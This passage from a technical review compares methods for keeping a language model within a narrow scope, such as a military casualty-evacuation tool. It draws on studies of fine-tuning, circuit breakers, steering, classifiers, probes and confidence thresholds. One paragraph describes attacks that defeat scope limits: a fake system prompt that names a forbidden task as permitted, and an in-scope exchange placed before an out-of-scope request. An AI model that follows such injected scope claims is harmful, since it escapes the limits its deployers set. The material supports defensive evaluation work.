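With classification and generation in scope, the model trained with supervision refused 95% of out-of-scope requests of the kinds it had trained on, but only 28% of the unseen kinds. The same model with only a prompt refused 42% of the unseen kinds. Most likely, the trained model learned to decline things that look like maths or code, while thousands of tokens of stories and dialogue taught it to answer nearly everything else. An army that tested such a model only on the trained kinds would not find out that training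 had made it more likely to answer other out-of-scope requests.

Circuit breakers did much better on unseen kinds of request, despite the worry that out-of-scope outputs form no well-defined set. They are weaker on the task itself, where they falsely refuse as often as the prompted model in both runs and score almost the same, because the retain loss preserves the original model's mistakes along with the rest of its behaviour. Supervised training first should fix that, and it mostly did when classification and generation were in scope. With maths and programming in scope, however, the combination refused 26% of in-scope requests, while supervised training alone refused none. Yunis and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

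The results also vary a lot around these averages. The 79% for circuit breakers, for example, has a spread of 23 points either way. The gap between 28% and 79% is probably real, but smaller gaps may not be.

### Does variety in the reject examples fix supervised training?

Yunis and colleagues conclude that supervised training works best when the reject examples are diverse and that circuit breakers are better when they aren't. The 28% result is consistent with this, since the reject examples in that run came from only two kinds of request. With six kinds, in the run with maths and programming in scope, the refusal rate on unseen kinds of request after supervised training was 52%, which is 24 points above the system prompt. With two kinds, it was 14 points below.

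This comparison is hard to interpret because the scope changed too. A request for a recipe looks more like story writing than like a maths problem, so it should be easier to decline when only maths and programming are in scope. Better evidence comes from runs where the researchers kept the scope and the number of examples fixed and drew the reject examples from more and more kinds of request. With sentiment analysis in scope, supervised training got much better at declining unseen kinds as the variety grew, while circuit breakers did better when there was little variety. The pattern was less clear for other scopes. With summarisation in scope, for instance, DPO also did well with few kinds.

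Even so, the best method depends on what the deployer wants. With six reject kinds, supervised training still refused far fewer unseen requests than DPO (78%) or circuit breakers (96%). The harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the refusal rate on unseen kinds is about 68% for supervised training, 87% for DPO and 90% for circuit breakers. Supervised training has the fewest false refusals and nearly the highest task score, so a shop that wants a helpful assistant might reasonably choose it. On these numbers, an army that mainly fears improvised targeting advice probably wouldn't. But the evacuation tool has a single narrow task, as in the sentiment analysis runs, where supervised training with varied examples did best.

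The variety of training examples matters more than their number. Most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples, although DPO kept improving with more. An army should therefore use a few hundred requests of many kinds rather than thousands of requests for poems.

Some of those requests should be similar to the task. Yunis and colleagues also tested scopes as narrow as a single summarisation task, with all other summarisation out of scope. When training included the other summarisation tasks as reject examples, DPO and circuit breakers both did well at declining them. When it didn't, circuit breakers did much better than supervised training or DPO. But circuit breakers trained only on similar reject examples did very poorly on unrelated requests. The evacuation tool's reject set should therefore probably include both dose questions and poems.

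Circuit breakers are also hard to tune. Small changes in the number of training steps changed performance a lot, and the right layers to target varied between models. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend simpler methods, such as supervised training or a probe, unless the training examples lack variety. That advice suits most civilian deployers, who can easily gather varied examples. A military team with time to tune and test might still find circuit breakers worthwhile.

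All of these models are old by 2026 standards, and the study's 2026 AAAI version repeats the two main runs without updating them. Newer models probably follow a system prompt more closely, which would raise the baseline. It is harder to guess whether supervised training on two kinds of request would still make a newer model leakier. Size may also matter, since the larger models did better among Llama versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. A tool that has to run on a medic's device may well use a model in this size range.

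### What the training changes inside the model

To see how the methods work, Yunis and colleagues compared each token's representation in Mistral-7B before and after training. Supervised training and DPO changed representations only near the end of the request. Circuit breakers changed them throughout the request, though less for kinds of request not seen in training than for those that were. Supervised training followed by circuit breakers produced both patterns.

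After supervised training, the model apparently represents most of a request for a poem much as it did before, and its representations change only when it is about to reply. This late change is enough to produce a refusal because the model predicts the first word of its reply from the last position in the prompt. Yunis and colleagues suggest that changing only the end leaves "cracks" for users to exploit, and that circuit breakers leave fewer.

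The attack tests fit this idea. One attack added a false system prompt that named an out-of-scope task as the permitted one. Another put an in-scope exchange before the out-of-scope request, much as a medic might get a form and then ask for a dose. Prompting and supervised training resisted the attacks poorly overall, and DPO was inconsistent. Circuit breakers did better, though no method was close to perfect.

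But the representation analysis can't show that the location of the changes causes the difference. Circuit-breaker training directly optimizes for altered representations, so finding them mainly confirms that the training worked. The methods also differed in which layers the researchers adapted, with only the first 20 for circuit breakers and all 32 for supervised training and DPO. For each request, they compared only as many final tokens as the shortest request contained, so the analysis leaves out the start of longer requests. A more direct test would be to restore the original representations in the early part of a request and check whether the model still refuses.

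### Training on many scopes at once

In the IBM runs, each model learned one scope. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) instead trained models on hundreds of scopes so that they would learn to follow whichever scope the system prompt gave.

The NVIDIA team had a language model invent 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, such as health, taxes and travel. For each scenario, it wrote detailed instructions for a chatbot and two conversations that followed them, 1,080 in all. It then wrote five off-topic user messages, called "distractors", for each conversation. After "Your flight has been booked", for example, the user might ask how to get a pilot's licence. The researchers paired each distractor with a stock refusal and fine-tuned on the result. They set aside travel for tuning decisions and banking for the final test, which left 420 scenarios for training.

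They also asked two experts to write 100 distractors for 20 of the banking conversations. In the table, "model-written" distractors come from GPT-4 Turbo, and the acceptance rate was measured on the conversations with expert-written distractors.

| Model | Refusals, model-written | Refusals, expert-written | In-scope acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompt only | 74.0% | 52.5% | 99.7% |
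| NVIDIA 43B, before training | 22.9% | 10.1% | 99.1% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on GPT-4 Turbo's distractors | 99.2% | 74.7% | 99.5% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on Mixtral's distractors | 99.8% | 94.9% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | not reported | 16.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on Mixtral's distractors | not reported | 81.0% | 99.5% |

These results are good for a field absent from training, and much better than supervised training achieved on unseen kinds in the IBM runs. The difference may come from the number of scopes in the training data. A model trained on one scope can memorise what to decline, but a model trained on 420 has to compare each request with its instructions. The tests differ in too many other ways to be sure, including the models used and how far the out-of-scope requests were from the task.

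The drop from 99.2% to 74.7% matters more for an army. GPT-4 Turbo's distractors were mostly far from the task, and two-thirds of them broke the rule about the main subject. Only a third of the experts' distractors broke that rule, and the experts' wording was closer to the previous message. Sreedhar and colleagues give the example of a user who has just booked a flight to Miami and asks the bot about the best beaches nearby. Test requests written by the model that also wrote the training data will therefore make the trained model look better at declining than it is, so medics should write at least some of them.

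Training on distractors written by another model, Mixtral, raised the 43B model's refusals of the experts' distractors to 94.9%. Mixtral had mistakenly written some on-topic messages as distractors, and the researchers filtered out many of these. The remaining ones may have taught the model about requests close to its topic, or they may just have made it more likely to refuse, as its lower acceptance rate suggests. Nearly all the models became easier to distract as conversations grew longer.

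An army could copy the approach by inventing many tools, such as one for ordering rations and one for reporting vehicle faults, and training a single model to keep to each tool's written scope. It could then revise the evacuation tool's scope by editing the prompt. But because the model would take its scope from text, a user who could insert a convincing false scope might change what it declines.

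### Steering a model towards refusal

Activation steering changes neither the weights nor the prompt. Developers find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to refusing and add it while the model is running:

$$h'=h+Cv$$

where $h$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ the refusal direction and $C$ the strength. The obvious problem is that a constant push towards refusal also affects in-scope requests.

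In *EnSToM*, Suh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) measured this on the banking conversations from CantTalkAboutThis. They computed $v$ for Llama-2-7B by comparing its activations when a multiple-choice answer was to refuse with those when the answer was to engage, across 100 examples. They let $C$ depend on the *entropy* at layer 16, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Off-topic messages tended to have lower entropy there, so they made the push stronger as entropy fell.

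| Llama-2-7B | Off-topic messages refused | On-topic messages answered |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 28% | 94% |
| Constant steering | 80% | 70% |
| Steering scaled by entropy | 71% | 89.5% |

Scaling recovered most of the lost on-topic answers but modestly reduced refusals. It relies on a difference in entropy that is absent in some messages, and the researchers chose the layer and the threshold by hand. The trained 43B model did far better on similar messages, though it was six times the size and had much more data.

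*Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied steering to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. This is relevant to a medical tool that might one day read photographs of wounds. The researchers chose a subject such as biology or geography as the scope, then used 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope questions for training and the same numbers for testing.

To find the refusal direction, they appended "Sorry," to each out-of-scope question and averaged the resulting change in activations. This works even if the model would never have refused by itself. They then trained a small network to adjust the main model's activations on each request, minimising

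$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{out}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{in}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{orth}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{vision}}$$

The loss $L_{\text{out}}$ is small when out-of-scope activations move by the right amount in the refusal direction, and $L_{\text{in}}$ is small when in-scope activations change little. $L_{\text{orth}}$ keeps the average adjustments for in-scope and out-of-scope requests at right angles, and $L_{\text{vision}}$ makes the adjustment depend on the image as well as the text. The $\lambda$s weight the loss terms.

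Human judges checked the replies of four models on six subjects. The ranges cover all 24 combinations:

| Method | Out-of-scope refusals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0–28.5% | 0–35% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.5–100% | 0–46.5% |
| Steering with a fixed vector | 0–33.5% | 0–47.5% |
| Steering with the trained network | 79.5–99.5% | 0–10.5% |

The network was by far the most consistent method. The orthogonality loss was essential, because without it LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly refused 80.5% to 100% of in-scope questions, depending on the subject.

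The advantage over fine-tuning may be smaller than it looks. Yang and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's poor results to having only 200 samples, but Yunis and colleagues found that most methods worked with 128, so better tuning might have helped. Yang and colleagues also drew their test questions the same way as their training questions, so their refusal rates should be compared with the 95–100% that Yunis and colleagues got on trained kinds of request, rather than with the much lower rates on unseen kinds.

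If steering extends to unseen kinds of request, it would suit a unit whose mission changes. An army could train one small network for each approved scope and let an officer switch between them without altering the main model. Each network would still need its own examples and tests, and the tests would need to include questions that medics wrote about doses and targets and that the developers had never seen.

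## Classifiers that screen requests before the model answers

A trained refusal and a completed evacuation request come from the same weights, so an army that retrains a model to change one may disturb the other. It could instead use a *scope classifier*, a separate model that scores each request before the narrowed model answers. Let $p(x)$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that request $x$ is out of scope, and $t$ a threshold that the deployer sets. Then

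$$\text{output}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{fixed refusal} & \text{if } p(x)\ge t\\ \text{narrowed model's reply} & \text{if } p(x)<t\end{cases}$$

The evacuation model never receives a request that the classifier stops. This prevents it from writing a poem when someone asks for one, but it also prevents it from filling in the form for a casualty report that it would have handled well. Lowering $t$ stops more of both kinds of request. The evidence on how well this works is civilian, mostly from customer-service messages and news articles.

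### Intent detection in chatbots

Developers of banking and travel chatbots had to deal with out-of-scope requests before large language models existed. These chatbots assign each message to one of a fixed list of *intents*, such as "transfer money", and run the matching action. A classifier that has to choose from the list will choose an intent even when none fits.

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset now known as CLINC150 to measure how well classifiers recognise out-of-scope requests. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents and 1,200 requests that match none of them. For example, sending a text to your mother is in scope, but creating a contact for her is not. BERT, the best classifier tested on in-scope requests, chose the right intent for about 97% of them. It recognised only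 40% of out-of-scope requests after training on 100 examples of them, and 59% after training on 250. No method got above 66%. A version of BERT trained with nearly 15,000 Wikipedia sentences as extra out-of-scope examples also recognised 40%, perhaps because encyclopedia sentences look nothing like messages to a chatbot.

Researchers still test on CLINC150, as in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026). Small classifiers also remain in use, partly because large language models are slow and expensive to run on every message (*DROID*, 2025).

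Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, save that cost by running the large model only on doubtful messages. Their system, UDRIL, works as follows:

1. A small classifier ranks the intents.
2. A second function measures how poorly patterns from the training data reproduce the classifier's representation of the message. If the error is below a threshold, the system accepts the top intent.
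3. Otherwise, a tuned Llama 3.1 8B reads descriptions of the top three intents and picks one of them or "out of scope".

The researchers tuned Llama on ordinary messages, pairing each with three wrong intents and making "out of scope" the correct answer. They used no real out-of-scope messages. In a test on real messages to their company's chatbot, all of which were sent to Llama, tuning raised the share of out-of-scope messages it refused from 40% to 70%. On three public datasets, tuning lowered in-scope accuracy by up to 6 points.

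Because the system sends only doubtful messages to Llama, it can't catch out-of-scope messages that it doesn't send. On data from a fitness-supplement shop, the threshold that sent the fewest messages to Llama passed on 70% of the out-of-scope ones, so the system accepted the other 30% without Llama checking them. The threshold that sent the most passed on 96%. Another problem is that the evacuation tool has only one intent, which leaves no wrong intents to offer in training. An army could borrow some from its other tools, such as one for ordering rations.

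### GPT-4o on near requests

In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on near out-of-scope requests. They hid half the intents in each of six datasets and checked whether the model recognised messages about the hidden ones as out of scope. In their "hybrid" method, a small classifier proposes an intent and GPT-4o only accepts or rejects it. The table covers two of the datasets. BANKING77 consists entirely of banking questions, so its hidden intents are especially close to the visible ones. The in-scope score is out of 100 and falls when the system refuses an in-scope message or picks the wrong intent.

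| Method | BANKING77, out-of-scope refused | BANKING77, in-scope score | CLINC150, out-of-scope refused | CLINC150, in-scope score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier with a threshold | 42.5% | 92.7 | 56.0% | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o, intent names only | 66.0% | 77.2 | 82.9% | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples per intent | 54.9% | 90.6 | 87.1% | 94.8 |
| Hybrid, balanced prompt | 62.7% | 93.0 | 96.8% | 95.8 |
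| Hybrid, sceptical prompt | 84.0% | 89.7 | 99.4% | 90.5 |

On BANKING77, a more sceptical prompt raised refusals by 21 points and lowered performance on in-scope messages by only 3. Checking one proposed intent also seems much easier than choosing from a long list. Llama 3.1 70B refused 57% of out-of-scope CLINC150 messages when it had the full list with examples, and 95% when it checked one proposed intent. The evacuation tool would only need the easier kind of check, which is whether a message is a casualty report. But the BANKING77 results suggest that requests from the same field will still be hard to classify, though models newer than GPT-4o would probably do better.

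### A classifier trained on synthetic requests

Before an agency deploys a tool, it has no real user requests on which to train a classifier. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) tried to solve this problem for Singapore's Government Technology Agency in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*. Their classifier reads the system prompt, which states the tool's scope, and the user's request, then estimates the probability that the request is irrelevant to the system prompt.

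They had GPT-4o write the training data. They described what counts as off-topic, listed edge cases such as very short requests, and told GPT-4o to invent system prompts and write on-topic and off-topic requests for each one. To make the results differ, they varied the field, style and length and inserted random seed words. This produced more than 2 million pairs of system prompts and requests, split equally between on-topic and off-topic, but they used only a small part of them.

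They trained two designs. The *bi-encoder* turns the prompt and the request into vectors separately, then uses added layers to relate and classify them. The *cross-encoder* joins the two texts into one sequence, so the model can compare their words from the start. Both are small and take about 0.03 seconds per pair on a modest graphics processor. On 17,201 synthetic pairs kept out of training, the results were:

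| Method | Off-topic requests caught | Flagged requests that were off-topic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic requests | 97% | 94% |
| Similarity of general-purpose vectors | 42% | 97% |

These scores show that the classifiers can separate two kinds of text that GPT-4o writes. Chua and colleagues also paired system prompts at random with harmful requests from three other datasets. Most of these pairs should be easy to classify, since a request for a weapon, for example, has little to do with a healthcare policy bot. The cross-encoder caught only 74% to 83% of them, while the bi-encoder caught 86% to 99%. The cross-encoder had the higher synthetic scores, so anyone choosing by those scores would have picked the design that did worse on the other datasets.

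Synthetic data is even less informative about false refusals. GPT-4o would probably write tidy casualty reports, whereas a medic under fire may leave sentences unfinished, use a unit's slang and speak over noise that garbles the transcript. Invented requests also can't show which out-of-scope questions medics ask, or how often. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that real requests may differ significantly from the synthetic ones and suggest retraining on labelled real requests once a system is live. The agency has used the classifier internally since September 2024, but Chua and colleagues report no error rates from that use.

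### Probes on the model's own activations

To build their probe, Yunis and colleagues fed each request to an unmodified Mistral-7B. At every layer $\ell$, they averaged the activations $h_{\ell,i}$ over the request's $n$ tokens, leaving out the first because its values are abnormally large. They then scaled each average to length 1 and joined them into one long vector:

$$\bar h_\ell=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}h_{\ell,i},\qquad u=\left[\frac{\bar h_1}{\lVert\bar h_1\rVert},\dots,\frac{\bar h_L}{\lVert\bar h_L\rVert}\right]$$

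A two-layer network reads $u$ and outputs accept or reject. Training changes only this network.

In the two runs where the scope covered several kinds of task, the results were:

| Scope | False refusals | Refusals, trained kinds | Refusals, unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and generation | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Maths and programming | 4% | 100% | 93% |

With classification and generation in scope, the model given supervised training had refused only 28% of out-of-scope requests of unseen kinds. Its activations apparently contain information about the kind of request that the training did not teach it to use when refusing. However, the probe also stopped 19% of in-scope requests in that run, and this figure varied widely, with a spread of 21 points either way.

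Yunis and colleagues found that probes did poorly on smaller models, perhaps because those models compress information more tightly. That would be a problem for a tool on a medic's device. In a more encouraging follow-up by Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, simple probes on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights separated science and technology exam questions from others with over 90% accuracy at the best layers. But those subjects differ a lot in vocabulary, and the researchers describe their experiment as quite small.

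Averaging over tokens could also hide a short out-of-scope question inside a long report. If a medic gives a 200-token casualty report and adds a 10-token question about ketamine, the question contributes about 5% of the average. The probe may well accept the whole message, and the model may then answer both parts.

### Learning the scope from in-scope requests alone

The off-topic classifier and the probe both learn from examples of what to refuse, which are hard to get. When Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers for out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of the results were actually out of scope. An army might also want to keep realistic targeting questions out of a training set, but it has plenty of in-scope examples, such as casualty reports.

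*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) presents a method for learning a scope from in-scope text only. It uses *sparse autoencoders*, networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a set of about 16,000. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as financial terms. For each text, the method averages each feature's strength over the tokens, removes features common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest at each layer.

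The method then counts which features follow which from one layer to the next. For a given pair of adjacent layers, let $c_{ij}$ be the number of in-scope texts with feature $i$ at the earlier layer and feature $j$ at the later one, and let $c_i$ be the sum of these counts over all $j$. With $D$ features and a small constant $\alpha$, the estimated probability of the transition is

$$P(i\to j)=\frac{\alpha+c_{ij}}{\alpha D+c_i}$$

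A new text's score is the average of $-\log P(i\to j)$ over all its transitions, so unfamiliar transitions raise it. Suppose a feature for wounds appears in 1,000 casualty reports, and a feature for transport follows it in 900 of them. If ten features are active at the next layer in each report, $c_i$ is 10,000. With $\alpha=1$ and $D=16{,}000$, the transition from wounds to transport has a probability of $901/26{,}000$ and adds 3.4 to the sum. A transition from wounds that never occurred in training has a probability of $1/26{,}000$ and adds 10.2.

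Shaheen and Mendelson compared this with a *likelihood ratio*, which also needs only in-scope text. It compares a text's probability under a model tuned on in-scope text with its probability under the original model. The table shows how much in-scope text each method would wrongly stop on Gemma 2 2B with its threshold set to catch 95% of the out-of-scope text.

| In scope | Out of scope | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
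|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 11% | 0.3% |
| Newsgroup posts | Whole film reviews | 62% | 0.7% |
| One category of news (four runs) | The other three categories | 3–51% | 67–80% |
| Five voice-assistant intents | Two other intents | 15% | 15% |
| CLINC150's 150 intents | CLINC150's out-of-scope requests | 83% | 56% |

Neither method is reliably better. The likelihood ratio did much better on far text, but feature transitions did better on news. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the failure of feature transitions on CLINC150 to its 150 intents being more finely divided than the features. With the larger Gemma 2 9B, the figure for feature transitions fell to 48%, compared with 64% for the likelihood ratio.

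The evacuation tool's scope is far more uniform than CLINC150's, which should help, but the news results suggest that the method may learn the subject of the requests when the army needs it to learn the task. When business news was in scope, the technology articles that scored as most familiar were about company earnings, such as Intel's profits. A question about a casualty's ketamine dose could also score as familiar, because it shares so much with a casualty report.

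Even so, because the method needs no out-of-scope examples, it can't overfit to a few kinds of them, as supervised training apparently did. The army can also set the threshold using only casualty reports, for example so that 97% of them pass. It still needs out-of-scope requests for testing, because it can't tell from casualty reports how many dose questions would also pass.

### Why most refusals may be wrong

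When few requests are out of scope, even a good classifier can be wrong most of the times it refuses. Suppose a unit sends 1,000 requests, of which 20 (2%) are out of scope and the other 980 are casualty reports. The classifier catches 95% of the out-of-scope requests, or 19, but also wrongly stops 3% of the casualty reports, or about 29. Only about 39% of its 48 refusals are correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is out of scope, the classifier refuses a share $R$ of those and wrongly refuses a share $F$ of the rest, then

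$$\text{share of refusals that are right}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

The same classifier looks very different as $\pi$ changes:

| Out-of-scope share | Out-of-scope requests stopped | Casualty reports stopped | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 of 20 | 29 of 980 | 39% |
| 10% | 95 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 78% |
| 50% | 475 of 500 | 15 of 500 | 97% |

In Chua and colleagues' test, 99% of flags were correct, but half of the data was off-topic, and the percentage would be lower for a unit that rarely receives off-topic requests. Probability scores have the same problem. If a score of 0.9 is accurate when half of requests are out of scope, the true probability is only about 16% when 2% are. Test sets should therefore match the expected traffic, or testers should try several mixes, as *Prompting for the Unknown* does with language models that classify intents. On the real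 chatbot messages that Zaera and colleagues used, about half of the tuned system's out-of-scope flags were wrong.

If 2% of requests are out of scope, the classifier can wrongly stop only about 0.2% of casualty reports, or two in 980, for nine in ten refusals to be correct. None of the classifiers above has come close to that on near requests. The army might accept a worse ratio if the 19 requests were all about targets, but probably not if they were mostly for poems. Larson and colleagues treated false refusals as the lesser problem because a chatbot's user can try again. A medic with a bleeding casualty may not have time, and medics who learn that most refusals are mistakes will start to ignore the correct ones.

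### A separate classifier or a trained refusal?

A separate classifier is easier to audit than trained refusal. Testers can run 100,000 requests through Chua and colleagues' classifier in under an hour and get a score and a clear decision for each. With trained refusal, the model has to write a reply to every request, and someone has to judge whether it declined. However, a score doesn't show why the classifier accepted or rejected a request. Feature transitions come closest to offering reasons, since an officer could read which features made a request look familiar, but the feature labels can be misleading. For an article about Microsoft's messaging software, one of the decoded features was "terms related to electron interactions and superconductivity".

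A separate classifier is also easier to update when the mission changes, because the army can retrain or replace it without changing the evacuation model and rechecking the quality of the forms. A classifier that reads the scope as text may need only a new system prompt, although the army should still test the new wording. Probes are less convenient because they depend on one model's activations and may have to be retrained when that model is retuned. When an exercise turns into real fighting, casualty reports will contain injuries and threats that were absent from training. A classifier that learned only from in-scope requests may stop these reports because they are unfamiliar, just when the unit most needs the tool. An army would want reports from the new mission before relying on such a classifier, or a switch that lets an officer turn it off.

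The army could also use both, with a classifier in front of a model trained to decline. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of out-of-scope requests and the model alone would answer 15%. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.75% would be answered. If the classifier missed only requests that the model would also answer, 5% would be answered, the same as with the classifier and an untrained model that answers everything. Using both can also increase false refusals. If the classifier wrongly stops 3% of casualty reports and the model wrongly declines 4%, together they could refuse up to 7%.

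The classifier and the main model probably make related mistakes to some degree. Both may have learned from the same reject examples or from synthetic requests written by the same language model, and a probe uses the activations of the model it protects. Both may also miss an out-of-scope request that has been reworded to look in scope. Developers can reduce the overlap by training the two on requests from different writers and by including a classifier that doesn't use the main model's activations. They should then test the combined system, because multiplying the two miss rates could make it look several times safer than it is.

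## Answering only when confident enough

*Selective prediction* checks the model's answer, whereas a scope classifier checks the request before the model answers. The model writes a draft, the system estimates the probability that the draft is right, and the user sees it only if the estimate passes a threshold. This needs no examples of out-of-scope requests, which is useful to an army that has few of them. The method is sensible for holding back doubtful evacuation requests but weak at keeping a model within its scope, because the model may be confident, and right, about things the army never meant it to answer. The evidence is civilian and comes mostly from trivia questions and a video game.

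### Risk, coverage and Chow's rule

Two quantities describe a selective system:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{requests answered}}{\text{all requests}},\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{requests answered}}$$

If the evacuation tool answers 800 of 1,000 casualty reports and gets 16 of those 800 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its risk is 2%. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers risk if answers with higher confidence are more often correct.

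Where to put the threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs $c_e$ and an abstention costs $c_a$. If the draft is right with probability $p$, sending it has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_e$. Sending is cheaper than abstaining when

$$(1-p)\,c_e<c_a\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-\frac{c_a}{c_e}$$

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

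Suppose a wrong evacuation request carries a penalty of 20, because an aircraft may fly to the wrong place, and an abstention carries a penalty of 1, because the medic can read the report over the radio instead. The tool should then send a request only if its probability of being right is above $1-1/20=0.95$. If the radio is jammed and the abstention penalty is 5, the threshold falls to $1-5/20=0.75$. Sending a request with a 90% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 2, so the tool should withhold it in the first case and send it in the second. If the penalty for abstaining is at least as large as the penalty for an error, the tool should always answer.

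The 0.95 threshold is hard to reach for a nine-line request. Even if each line is right with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, the whole form is right only 91% of the time. The army might do better to apply the rule line by line, since a wrong grid reference does far more harm than a wrong nationality.

Chow's rule also requires $p$ to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the forms scored 0.9 are right. Many confidence scores only rank answers by how doubtful they are. An army can use such a score to withhold the most doubtful fifth of its forms, but it can't use 0.95 as a threshold until it has checked the scores against labelled reports.

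### What a statistical guarantee promises

Some methods for setting the threshold guarantee, with a confidence of 95% for example, that the risk on future requests stays below a stated limit. The developer runs the system on labelled requests, called calibration data, and uses the results to pick the threshold.

The simplest version fixes the threshold beforehand. Suppose the tool then answers $k$ calibration reports and gets them all right. If its true risk were $r$, the chance of that would be $(1-r)^k$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

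$$r=1-0.05^{1/k}$$

If the tool answers 300 reports with no errors, $r$ is about 1%, so the army can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the forms the tool sends will be wrong. If the army tries several thresholds on the same reports and keeps the best one, it needs a stricter calculation.

The formula uses the same $r$ for the calibration reports and for future ones, which is justified only if both come from the same distribution. A guarantee based on reports from an exercise may therefore fail in real fighting. The guarantee also limits only the average error rate. If 1% of the reports the tool answers involve chemical weapons, the tool could get all of them wrong and still meet a 1% limit.

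Calibrating on casualty reports gives no guarantee about dose questions. The army could add dose questions to the calibration data, but it would have to decide whether a correct dose counts as an error. If it doesn't, the model could answer any number of dose questions correctly and still meet the guarantee. If it does, the threshold has to rise until few dose questions pass, which will also block most reports if the model is as confident about doses as about reports.

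### Why confidence is not scope

The argument against using a confidence threshold to enforce scope goes like this:

1. A confidence score estimates whether the model's answer is right.
2. Whether a request is in scope depends on what the deployer decided, not on whether the model can answer it correctly.
3. A capable general model answers many out-of-scope requests correctly, and a good confidence score is high when the answer is correct.
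4. So many out-of-scope requests will pass the threshold.

If this is right, better confidence estimates won't help, because they would raise the scores of correct answers about doses along with those of correct forms.

The usual ways of estimating confidence bear out the first premise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested four:

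- **Mean log-probability:** average the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer.
- **P(True):** show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False".
- **Semantic entropy:** sample ten more answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how spread out the groups are.
- **Probe:** predict from the model's activations whether its answer is right.

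None of these methods takes the scope as an input. Semantic entropy, for example, is $H=-\sum_g p_g\log p_g$, where $p_g$ is the share of sampled answers in group $g$, and each group contains answers with the same meaning. If a user asks an evacuation model how many litters fit in a particular helicopter and all ten sampled answers agree, $H$ is 0 and the answer passes. If the user asks for a poem and the ten samples have ten different meanings, $H=\log 10$, or about 2.3, and the system declines. It should decline, but it does so because the poems differ, not because the request is out of scope. A question about the capital of France is also out of scope, but it would pass because the sampled answers would agree.

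Zhang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of scale for the third premise. They used semantic entropy to rank how certain Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, was of its answers to general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Of the most certain 46% of answers, only 3.2% were wrong. An evacuation tool built on that model that tolerated 5% errors could therefore answer nearly half of such questions, all of them out of scope. A threshold does stop some out-of-scope answers. On PopQA, a harder set, 28% of answers were wrong even among the most confident fifth, so a strict threshold would withhold nearly every answer.

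Armies exclude requests for reasons other than model error, such as who has the authority to decide, so an army may object to a leak even when the answer is correct. If it excluded doses only because the model gets them wrong, confidence would be a better test than scope, and the army should perhaps widen the scope. The strike question may have no reference answer against which to judge a response "right", though all four methods would still produce a score.

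Adding scope to Chow's rule makes the difference clear. Let $q$ be the probability that a request is in scope, and let answering an out-of-scope request cost $c_o$, whether or not the answer is right. Declining such a request costs nothing. The system should then answer when

$$q(1-p)\,c_e+(1-q)\,c_o<q\,c_a\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{c_o}{c_o+c_a-(1-p)\,c_e}$$

as long as $p$ passes Chow's threshold. (If it doesn't, the system should always decline.) With $c_e=c_o=20$ and $c_a=1$, even a model that is certain to be right should decline unless $q$ is above $20/21$, or about 95%. If an abstention costs 5, $q$ still has to be above 80%. No value of $p$ makes up for a low $q$, and the army has to get $q$ from something that takes the scope into account, such as a classifier.

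### Does tuning make out-of-scope requests look uncertain?

The best reply is to dispute the third premise. After training on 5,000 casualty reports, the evacuation model is no longer a general model, and a question about ketamine might be unfamiliar enough to lower its confidence.

There is some support for this. The likelihood ratio that Shaheen and Mendelson tested did pick out far requests after tuning, but it is a scope classifier, because it measures how familiar a text is rather than how likely an answer is to be right. Suh and colleagues found lower entropy for off-topic messages, meaning the model looked more certain about them. This hints at the opposite pattern, although that model had not been tuned on banking.

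Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran a more relevant experiment in *SEAT*. They started with two models that reliably admitted ignorance when asked about things they couldn't know. They fine-tuned copies on new facts, either invented (the PISTOL and TOFU datasets) or taken from news in the first half of 2025. They then asked unanswerable questions unrelated to the tuning data, and people judged whether each reply properly admitted ignorance.

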